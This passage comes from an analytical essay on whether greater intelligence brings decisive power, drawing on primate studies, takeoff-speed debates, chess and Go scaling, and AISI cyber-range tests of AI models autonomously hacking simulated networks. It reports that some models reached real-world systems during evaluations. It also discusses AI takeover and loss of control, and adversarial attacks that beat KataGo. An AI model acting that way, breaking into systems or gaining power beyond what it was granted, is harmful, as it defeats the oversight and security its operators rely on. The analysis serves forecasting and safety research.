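The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others reject step 4. They hold that humans owe their power mostly to cumulative culture, in which people learn from others, add something and pass it on, since nobody invents a kayak or a vaccine alone. On this view, a lone human is not that much cleverer than a chimpanzee, and the decisive change was that our ancestors became good at copying.

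In the best-known test, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right, and the orangutans 59 percent. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes about a third.

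Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) then tested whether groups could build on their own discoveries. Their puzzle box had three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached the third stage, often with help from others. Only one of 33 chimpanzees got that far, after about thirty hours with the box.

These results support Henrich, but they compare apes with toddlers. A two-year-old's reasoning about objects still has years to develop, so a tie at that age does not mean that adult humans would tie with apes. The social tasks also had human experimenters, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

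### The dispute over Tasmania

If human power comes mainly from culture, a group that is too small should lose technology even if its members have the same brains as other humans. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas separated the island from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler toolkit than the people across the strait, and had stopped making bone tools and eating fish.

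Henrich explained the loss with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, by a typical amount α. Copies also vary by an amount β, so a few turn out better. In a population of N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill grows if the group's size, N, is large enough for the lucky copies to make up for the losses. The group needs about 1,700 people to keep a skill if α is eight times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β. A shrinking group would therefore lose its hardest crafts first and keep the easy ones.

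Other researchers doubt that this is what happened. Dwight Read (2006) argued that the complexity of foragers' tools follows the climate and the risks of getting food more closely than it follows population, and that the Tasmanians' tools suited their island. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) found the evidence for a general link between population and technology too weak to rely on. The timing also fits the explanation poorly, since fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites only about 3,800 years ago, thousands of years after the island became isolated. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten Pacific island societies and found more kinds of fishing gear where there were more people. Tasmania is weak evidence for Henrich's view, and the experiments with children and apes support it better.

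### What the cultural reply means for machines

If Henrich is right, the gain in power might have been a one-time event, because a species can start to accumulate knowledge only once. Machines that learn from human writing already benefit from that step, so a better machine might not get a second jump of the same size.

Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only just over the threshold. People pass on skills through years of speech, writing and practice, and much of what an expert knows is lost when the expert dies. An AI system could pass a complete skill to another copy of itself. In Henrich's equation, perfect copying makes α zero, so nothing is lost even in a tiny population. But it also removes lucky variations, so improvements would have to come from deliberate research.

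Yudkowsky also gives the best objection to his own reply, which is that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. A thousand creatures that pass on 1 percent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing, but it doesn't follow that a thousand that pass on everything could outdo a hundred million people who pass on 1 percent. He answers that the printing press only improved on writing and speech, yet seems to have brought larger gains than either.

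A chess game from 1999 gives some idea of how much a group is held back when its members can't fully share their skills. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against more than fifty thousand people. About five thousand voted on a typical move, and several young masters advised them. The crowd played far better than its strongest member could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, but he won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky argues that the crowd was limited because it could not copy its best player's skill into everyone else. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions, which makes his win less impressive.

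*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that AI has little to gain from a change like the arrival of human culture. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. AI developers have no comparable loss to recover, because each leading model uses several times more computing than the one before. If the factor is five, all the earlier models together used only a quarter as much computing as the newest, so reusing all of that work would save little.

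That seems right about training, but it doesn't cover what AI systems learn while they work. If thousands of copies pool each day's experience every night, no human profession can match them. Pooling favours whoever runs the most copies, so it matters in a race between projects as well as in one between machines and people.

### Evolution was not trying to build engineers

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that AI takeoff will be gradual because a worse version of something usually comes first. He therefore has to explain why no apes of intermediate power came before humans. He says chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution selected them for surviving and breeding, which hardly requires science. A few simple changes could then greatly improve an ability that evolution had neglected. AI developers, by contrast, aim at usefulness the whole time, so they should find such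 changes early and in small steps.

According to the reply, the jump can be explained without assuming anything odd about intelligence, because abilities that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. On tasks that chimpanzees evolved to do, such as finding food and managing rivals, humans have a much smaller advantage.

Yudkowsky answers that the jump is still evidence about what minds are possible. Evolution added relatively few genes to an ape, and the resulting species could do nuclear physics, although none of its ancestors had been selected for that ability. So a small change in design can make a mind capable in many fields at once, regardless of what the process that produced the change was selecting for.

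In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) tests Christiano's reply by estimating two probabilities. He gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes could have made other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that AI developers will keep finding all the simple changes that would make their systems much more powerful.

Ngo suggests that other animals may lack advanced culture because culture is nearly useless to an animal that copies badly. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes, on average, at the tenth learner. At 95 percent it comes at the 20th, and at 99 percent at the 100th. A steady improvement in copying would then bring a sudden gain in culture, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. Ngo put a 40 percent probability on this kind of explanation, 45 percent on Christiano's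 (that evolution did not select for advanced culture directly), and 15 percent on the possibility that the skills are too complex for other animals.

AI developers may overlook an ability their systems lack, much as evolution did, because they leave most of the design to automatic training. AI researchers have also overlooked important ideas before. Many of them dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. A reader objected that this argument confuses developers' skill with their aim, since even clumsy developers would see fairly smooth progress if they kept judging each system by how useful it was.

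This objection has some force, and Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff. Christiano's reply does weaken the case for using chimpanzees to forecast AI, but it concerns how abruptly power arrives. A modest advantage in design, reached by small steps, could still be worth a great deal to its owner.

### Modern brains, little power

The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, and those people already had brains about as large as ours. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. So for about 96 percent of our history, people with large brains lived by hunting and gathering, and there were probably only a few million of them at the end of that time. If intelligence brought humans power, it did so only after a long delay.

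Part of the answer is that the human brain reached its present size before its present shape. Simon Neubauer and colleagues (2018) found that it became as round as it is today only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, though nobody knows how much that changed people's thinking. Hunter-gatherers were also powerful enough to settle every continent except Antarctica. Many large animals died out soon after people arrived, although a changing climate may have contributed.

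Most of the answer lies in the difference between the ability to learn and what someone has learned. One contributor to *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* points out that a Stone Age child may have had nearly the same potential as a modern one but grew up without the training. This supports Henrich, because human power grew enormously during the last 12,000 years while the brain hardly changed.

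It is much less reassuring about machines. At 25 years per generation, humans have had 12,000 rounds of teaching in 300,000 years. If AI systems passed on their knowledge once a day, 12,000 rounds would take 33 years, and if they did so once an hour, 500 days. They would also start with the knowledge in our libraries, so they would not have to rediscover it.

Some of the delay would remain, because crops have to grow and experiments have to run. Yudkowsky observes that astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time, so doubling their thinking speed would mostly make them more frustrated. But he adds that many laboratories close at night so the staff can sleep. In those laboratories, researchers' time limits the work, and a machine that never slept would speed it up.

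### What differences among people show

Living people offer a more direct test, since they differ in intelligence and researchers can observe what they do with it. Among people, brain size correlates only weakly with measured intelligence. Yudkowsky puts the correlation at about 0.3, and a later study of more than 13,000 people by Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found 0.19.

Measured intelligence is only weakly linked to income. Tarmo Strenze (2007) reviewed many long-term studies and found a correlation of about 0.2. A person who scores one standard deviation (15 IQ points) above average would be expected to earn about a fifth of a standard deviation more than average.

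The link between intelligence and invention is stronger. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2017) used Finnish test scores and found that a high IQ had almost five times as large a direct effect on the chance of becoming an inventor as having a high-income father. Family background matters more in American data. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from below-median-income families, and that early maths scores explained only about a third of the gap.

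Command over other people is closer to what power means here. Renée Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, examined Swedish chief executives' scores on military intelligence tests. The typical head of a large company had scored higher than about 83 percent of men. About one Swedish man in six scored at least as high, but very few of them ran a large company.

Among people, extra intelligence seems to help more with solving problems than with gaining control. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, was far more than twice as productive as an average scientist, apparently without a brain even twice the usual size. Governments sought his advice, but he never governed anyone. A sceptic could fairly use this against step 5.

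This range of intelligence is too narrow to settle the question, however. All these people have the same kind of brain, and nobody could have predicted farming by comparing clever chimpanzees with dull ones. IQ is also a ranking, so a score of 150 does not mean one and a half times the intelligence of a score of 100. A brilliant person also has only one body, needs sleep, and depends on the cooperation of people who are nearly as clever. An AI system that could run as ten thousand copies would escape some of these limits even if each copy were no cleverer than von Neumann.

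## Cyberattack tests and repeated contests: when a small edge decides the outcome

Hacking tests give more direct evidence about machines than comparisons with apes or between clever and average people. A model that breaks into a computer network has overcome the owner's defences, which is a modest form of power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, builds imitation company networks and lets models attack them without human help. In December 2026 it reported that an OpenAI model had failed every attempt on the institute's hardest network, and that the company's next model had succeeded every time.

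### Two imitation company networks

AISI describes its earlier network, The Last Ones, as about 20 machines in four linked sub-networks. A full takeover needs 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at that limit. The April report gives no cost per run.

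This was an easy target compared with real companies. AISI had deliberately left a way in, and the models had access to the network from the start. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the test didn't penalize models for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

The December network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in its title solved the network in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

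| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median cost of a success | – | $429 | $168 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |

A model that succeeds 94 percent of the time has about an even chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so twelve straight successes don't prove that a model always succeeds.

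AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The network had automatic defences but no security staff to respond to an attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The models still had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

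These conditions make it hard to say how the models would do against a real company. They do less to explain why one model failed where the others succeeded, since all three attacked the same network. Sol was still a capable attacker. It nearly completes The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and AISI thought it might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

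### How big was the step between the models?

On general tests, GPT-6 Astra was a modest improvement on Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 53 on its index of general ability, against 47 for Sol. On the firm's coding index the score rose from 55 to 62, although Astra did worse on one of the coding tests and on a separate test of professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar gain at operating a computer, from 65.7 to 72.6 percent. These figures may still overstate the general improvement, since OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two models performed about equally on the general index at launch.

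The research group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, but its figure for Sol is too uncertain to help. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

Security tests show a much larger difference. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare the two models, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

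| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks in evading defences | 51% | 52% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The figures support the conclusion that a gain of a few points in general ability can come with a doubling of one dangerous ability. The December result doesn't show that a tiny gain in hacking skill turned failure into complete success, because GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many of the real-system challenges and still failed most of them, including all those in the hardest group.

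### Tasks that fail if any step fails

On a long task, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of success. Suppose a task has n steps, a failure at any step ruins it, and a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The system then completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability at each step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
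|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 74% | 38% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 85% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Over 100 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 97 to 99.5 percent makes success about thirteen times as likely. The increase looks small, but it cuts errors to a sixth, from 3 in 100 steps to 1 in 200. That may be hard to do, so the formula alone doesn't show that success is easy to achieve.

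On The Last Ones, 3 successes in 10 attempts would correspond to 96.3 percent reliability at each of the 32 steps. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May 2026, which would correspond to 98.4 percent. Two extra points of reliability at each step would therefore be enough to double the success rate.

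Irregular's results roughly follow the pattern the formula predicts, with a small difference on short network tasks and a large one on long attacks. The formula also implies that a system that never fails a short task should never fail a chain of them, but GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the short network tasks and 59 percent on the long attacks. Long attacks also require planning and the ability to recover from mistakes.

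Retrying failed steps greatly improves the odds of completing a long attack. A system with 97 percent reliability per step completes 100 steps only 5 percent of the time, but 91 percent of the time if it can retry each failed step once. In AISI's networks, a failed step used little more than time and tokens. A watchful security team would prevent many of those retries. Even with only a 1 percent chance of noticing each step, defenders would detect a 100-step attack 63 percent of the time. Irregular also found almost no improvement in evading defences.

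### Contests with many rounds

A small edge can also add up over many rounds. Suppose one side has a 55 percent chance of winning each round, which is a lead of about 35 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. It wins a best-of-11 match 63 percent of the time, a best-of-101 match 84 percent of the time, and a best-of-1,001 match 99.9 percent of the time, because luck tends to cancel out over a long match while the edge remains. A side with a 51 percent chance in each round needs a match of about 2,500 rounds to have the same 84 percent chance of winning it.

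The loser of such a match can play again, but domination is closer to a game in which the loser of each round hands over one unit of resources and play stops when one side has everything. If both sides start with 10 units, a side with a 55 percent chance of winning each round takes everything 88 percent of the time. If that side starts with 5 of 100 units, it takes everything 63 percent of the time, and if it starts with one, 18 percent.

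So a small but slightly better party could absorb a much larger one if the rounds continue, the stakes stay small and the larger party never changes its strategy. Real opponents usually respond after a few losses by copying the winner, finding allies or refusing to play. A rival that expects to lose slowly may also prefer to risk everything on one early round.

Repetition sometimes helps the weaker side instead. An attacker may need only one success, and a system with a 5 percent chance per attempt has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 19 attempts. The system with 99.5 percent reliability has nearly the same chance in a single attempt. A follower with a bigger budget can therefore make up for a worse model if failed attempts are cheap, but the better model keeps its advantage if the first failure alerts the target.

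### Defenders, luck and access

All these calculations hold the opponent fixed, but defenders can use AI too. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used leading models to look for faults in its own systems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, received more than a thousand security fixes in one month.

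Attackers may still benefit more from AI than defenders. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Two months later the centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers used no new weaknesses and that cheap open models had helped lower their costs. These attacks evidently did not depend on owning the best model.

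Followers also cross the same thresholds later, so a leader may have only months to use a capability that nobody else has. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot has since released the model for others to run themselves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes an argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already level with Mythos Preview on a range of security tests.

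In many contests, better thinking helps little because other limits remain. Experiments still take time, and a cleverer general with no ammunition still loses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that chance is another limit. They think human forecasters already predict events such as elections nearly as well as possible, because the events are partly random.

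Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that power depends more on access and institutions than on intelligence. Like Henrich, they attribute humanity's power more to tools and knowledge than to the brain. On this view, society can limit what AI systems are allowed to control even if it does not limit how capable they become.

AISI's tests partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since the models began with access that somebody else had provided. But hacking can give a model access that nobody granted. Martin reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means. Rules about access fail if the computers that enforce them are hacked, so a capable system can gain some of the power that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to institutions, but not all of it, because controlling a company's network does not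 make its staff obey, let alone an army.

### Must any single step be decisive?

States that expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage have a reason to race for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question that reason in *Against racing to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They picture AI development as a series of capability levels, where perhaps no single step gives an AI's owner a decisive advantage over a rival one level below. An owner at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, even if an owner at level 16 could not. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level, a one-step lead is decisive.

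They give several reasons to think that a lead of many levels would be hard to gain. Rivals could copy or steal the leader's model, or sabotage its data centres. Military strength may also depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a country cannot build quickly while robotics lags behind other AI.

Other writers expect a decisive step. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the paper quotes, wrote in 2024 that "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." Zero Energy, where one model made no progress and its successor won every time, could seem to support this view, but both models attacked the same fixed target. The ladder argument concerns a leader facing a rival one step behind, so a fairer test would have GPT-6 Astra attack a network that GPT-5.6 Sol was defending. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends adding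 active defenders to such tests, but because passive networks may soon be too easy for leading models.

An intelligence explosion might also raise the leader many levels before anyone else advanced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the leading systems, in which case no state would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a state not to race, but an AI could still become the single winner.

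Nuclear deterrence is a more plausible place for a decisive step, because it has the same all-or-nothing structure as a long cyberattack. To strike first without suffering retaliation, a country has to find every one of its enemy's hidden weapons. If the enemy has ten missile submarines, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of locating each one finds all ten 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it finds them all 90 percent of the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves warn that AI could make submarines and warheads much easier to locate, so this step might matter even against a rival whose technology was otherwise almost as good. The rival could respond by building more submarines or by preparing to launch at the first warning. Even with a 99 percent chance of locating each of the ten submarines, the attacker would face one chance in ten that a submarine survived to fire back.

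## Chess and Go programs: what more computing buys above human level

Computers have played full games of chess since 1957, and a single rating scale measures play from beginner level to far above the world champion. Few other fields have such a long record of machines approaching and then passing the human level, so games are a good test of the claim that capability keeps rising with compute beyond that level.

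### How Elo ratings work

The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 64 percent. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 (91 percent), and a lead of 800 means odds of 100 to 1.

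Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. For the same reason, ratings from two groups of players are comparable only if members of the two groups have played one another.

### What ten times the computing power buys

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, during which the programs' computing power grew about 100-million-fold. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. At either rate, a program with ten times the computing power of its rival should score about 80 percent against it.

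Chess programs' ratings kept rising after they passed those of the best humans. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has had. By 2021 the program Stockfish was rated 3,547. With a lead of 665 points, a program has an expected score of 98 percent. The exact gap is uncertain because the chess data since 2006 come from tournaments in which programs play only one another. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a program level with Carlsen would need roughly 560 times as much to gain those 665 points.

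Differences in computing power account for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 percent in Go. The chess figure probably overstates the effect of hardware, since programmers were improving their methods during the same decades. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at world-champion level on an ordinary 1994 computer, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Still, faster hardware does improve play. IBM's engineers had estimated a gain of 200 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed and used that estimate to plan the machine.

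The study also covers weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, which Thorstad cited along with chess and Go as evidence of shrinking gains. Ten times the computing power cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. It added 6.7 points on a 100-point scale for predicting protein shapes, though that estimate rests on only five programs. At the oil company BP, a tenfold increase raised the success rate of exploratory offshore wells by 43 percentage points, after adjusting for the easy sites running out. That linear trend cannot last, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent and so can rise by 43 points at most twice.

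### Experiments with Hex

Historical records mix the gains from better hardware with the gains from better software. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, separated them by using the same method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. In Hex, two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. An existing program plays perfectly on boards of that size, so Jones could measure how close each network came to perfect play.

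On every board, networks trained with less than some minimum amount of compute played no better than chance. Above that minimum, the best networks gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until they reached perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

The networks' ability rose smoothly. Jones had wondered whether it would jump, as it might if a network hit on a key insight. The smooth rise is evidence against Yudkowsky's idea of a machine that becomes far more powerful with one last gear, although Hex's rules are so simple that there may be no such gear to find.

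A Hex program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the time. Christiano pointed out to Jones that a simple game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the player who draws two wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps more compute just gives a program more strategies to pick from, though Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

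Jones also found that a network with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the compute per move. A follower could therefore match a leader with ten times its training compute by using about fifteen times as much compute on each move. That may be practical for one important game, but it is a serious handicap if the follower wants to run many copies. With equal hardware for playing, the leader could run 10,000 copies and the follower about 670 of the same strength.

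### Why "linear" depends on the scale

The Elo formula is simpler when written in terms of each player's strength, S. Player A's expected score against player B is S_A / (S_A + S_B), so a player with strength 10 has odds of 10 to 1 against a player with strength 1. The Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ S, so strengths of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 become ratings of 0, 400, 800 and 1,200. A program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so those odds grow exponentially.

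Ord answers the claim that chess programs improve only linearly by pointing out that the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning. We can't tell from the games which scale is the natural one for intelligence.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) applies the same conversion to compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of Elo points, strength grows as compute raised to a power, α, equal to that number of points divided by 400. Neumann and Gros trained programs on two small games, Connect Four and Pentago, and converted Jones's Hex results for comparison. The table adds the chess and Go figures, which are based on the computing power of the machines used for playing, while the other two rows are based on the compute used for training.

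| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Power α | Expected score with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Go | 246 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Hex | 500 | about 1.3 | 95% |

Doubling the compute multiplies a chess program's odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.5 and a Hex program's by about 2.4. Measured by these odds, strength grows more slowly than compute in chess and faster than compute in Hex. In both games, each doubling adds a fixed number of Elo points, though the number is larger in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain why the gain is so much larger in Hex, but suggest that the game itself or the design of the networks may be responsible.

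The scale used to measure playing strength doesn't affect how often the better program wins or how much compute a developer needs to win 80 percent of its games. Whatever the scale, a leader with ten times its rival's compute keeps the same odds of winning if both increase their compute a thousandfold.

Ord points out that if a quantity grows without bound by some date, so does its logarithm, which matters for his conditions for a runaway feedback loop. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound by some date, the other does too. Strength and Elo are similar, but percentage scores are not similar to either because they stop at 100. A program's Elo rating could in principle rise for ever while its expected score against Carlsen rose from 98 percent towards 100. But whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale, even among similar measures.

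### Programs that taught themselves

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the programs that improved fastest. Its program AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, started with only the rules and played random moves at first.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, becoming "its own teacher" (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). For each position, a neural network gives every move a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds better moves than the network first proposed. The program plays itself using those better moves, and training adjusts the network to predict both the moves and the winner. The next search then starts from better estimates and finds even better moves.

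Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report that it passed the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours, although that version had trained for months. After three days and 4.9 million games it beat the older version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for forty days on 29 million games. A tournament among the programs gave these ratings:

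| Program | Elo rating | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat the European champion, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | won 60 of 60 online games against top professionals, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | none reported |

Thompson and colleagues put the best human player, Shin Jinseo, at about 3,800, though on ratings from a different pool of games.

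Learning from human examples turned out to be a handicap. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate strong human players. It was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol went against centuries of accepted wisdom, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly treats it as evidence that programs trained on rewards can discover things no person has taught them.

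In December 2017 DeepMind applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and the leading shogi program after less than two, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating practice games. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so better judgement made up for a nearly 900-fold disadvantage in search. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong, though only the method was general, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and the chess network could not play Go.

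The gains slowed as training continued. In chess, AlphaZero drew level with Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The finished program then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. The last 400,000 steps, more than half of the training, therefore added about 100 points, though the comparison is rough because the match allowed far more time per move. The slowdown may be due to chess itself, because perfect play probably leads to a draw, so even a perfect player could not beat a very good one every time. Go left more room for improvement. AlphaGo Zero's longer run finished more than 1,400 points above AlphaGo Lee, but it took forty days, while the shorter run had passed AlphaGo Lee in a day and a half.

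### What happened to DeepMind's lead

DeepMind published its method but not its program, and others used the method to rebuild the program. Leela Zero, a public project that pooled volunteers' computers, began in late 2017 and ran for years. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, described in a 2019 paper, won all twenty of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top thirty.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo, a later program, became stronger than ELF OpenGo with about one-fiftieth of the computing. KataGo took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with about 74 GPU-years for ELF. AlphaZero's main Go run took the equivalent of about 41 years on a single Google chip, spread over thousands of chips.

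Much of KataGo's saving in computing came from richer feedback. AlphaZero's feedback was only whether it had won or lost, which didn't identify the part of the board that had decided the game. KataGo was also trained to predict who would own each point at the end, so its errors could be traced to particular parts of the board. Wu released the code and the trained networks, and several people have since used the code to train a program from nothing to strong amateur level in days on one GPU. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes up KataGo's methods for chess with limited computing power, but warns that methods that save computing in Go may not do so in chess.

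DeepMind's seemingly enormous lead in Go lasted about two years, and the program that caught up needed a small fraction of the computing. But conditions made catching up easy. DeepMind had published its method and had little reason to keep competing at Go. The programs also generated their own practice data, so a follower needed only computing time to produce it. A company that hid its methods and kept improving its system would be much harder to catch.

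### Weak players that beat the strongest programs

Elo ratings imply that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, but it lost to human amateurs.

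The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and sometimes lowers this estimate only one move before the capture. Searching more positions helps, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of the games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

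One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a leading KataGo program in more than 90 percent of games. The player also beat other superhuman programs. Players, including professionals, had used KataGo for years without anyone noticing the flaw.

KataGo's developers began to add ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attack stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their program further and it won 47 percent of games against the repaired version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

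| Defence | Best result of a newly trained attacker, with KataGo or its replacement examining 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| More training on known ring positions | won 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | won 42% |
| A different type of neural network | won 78% |

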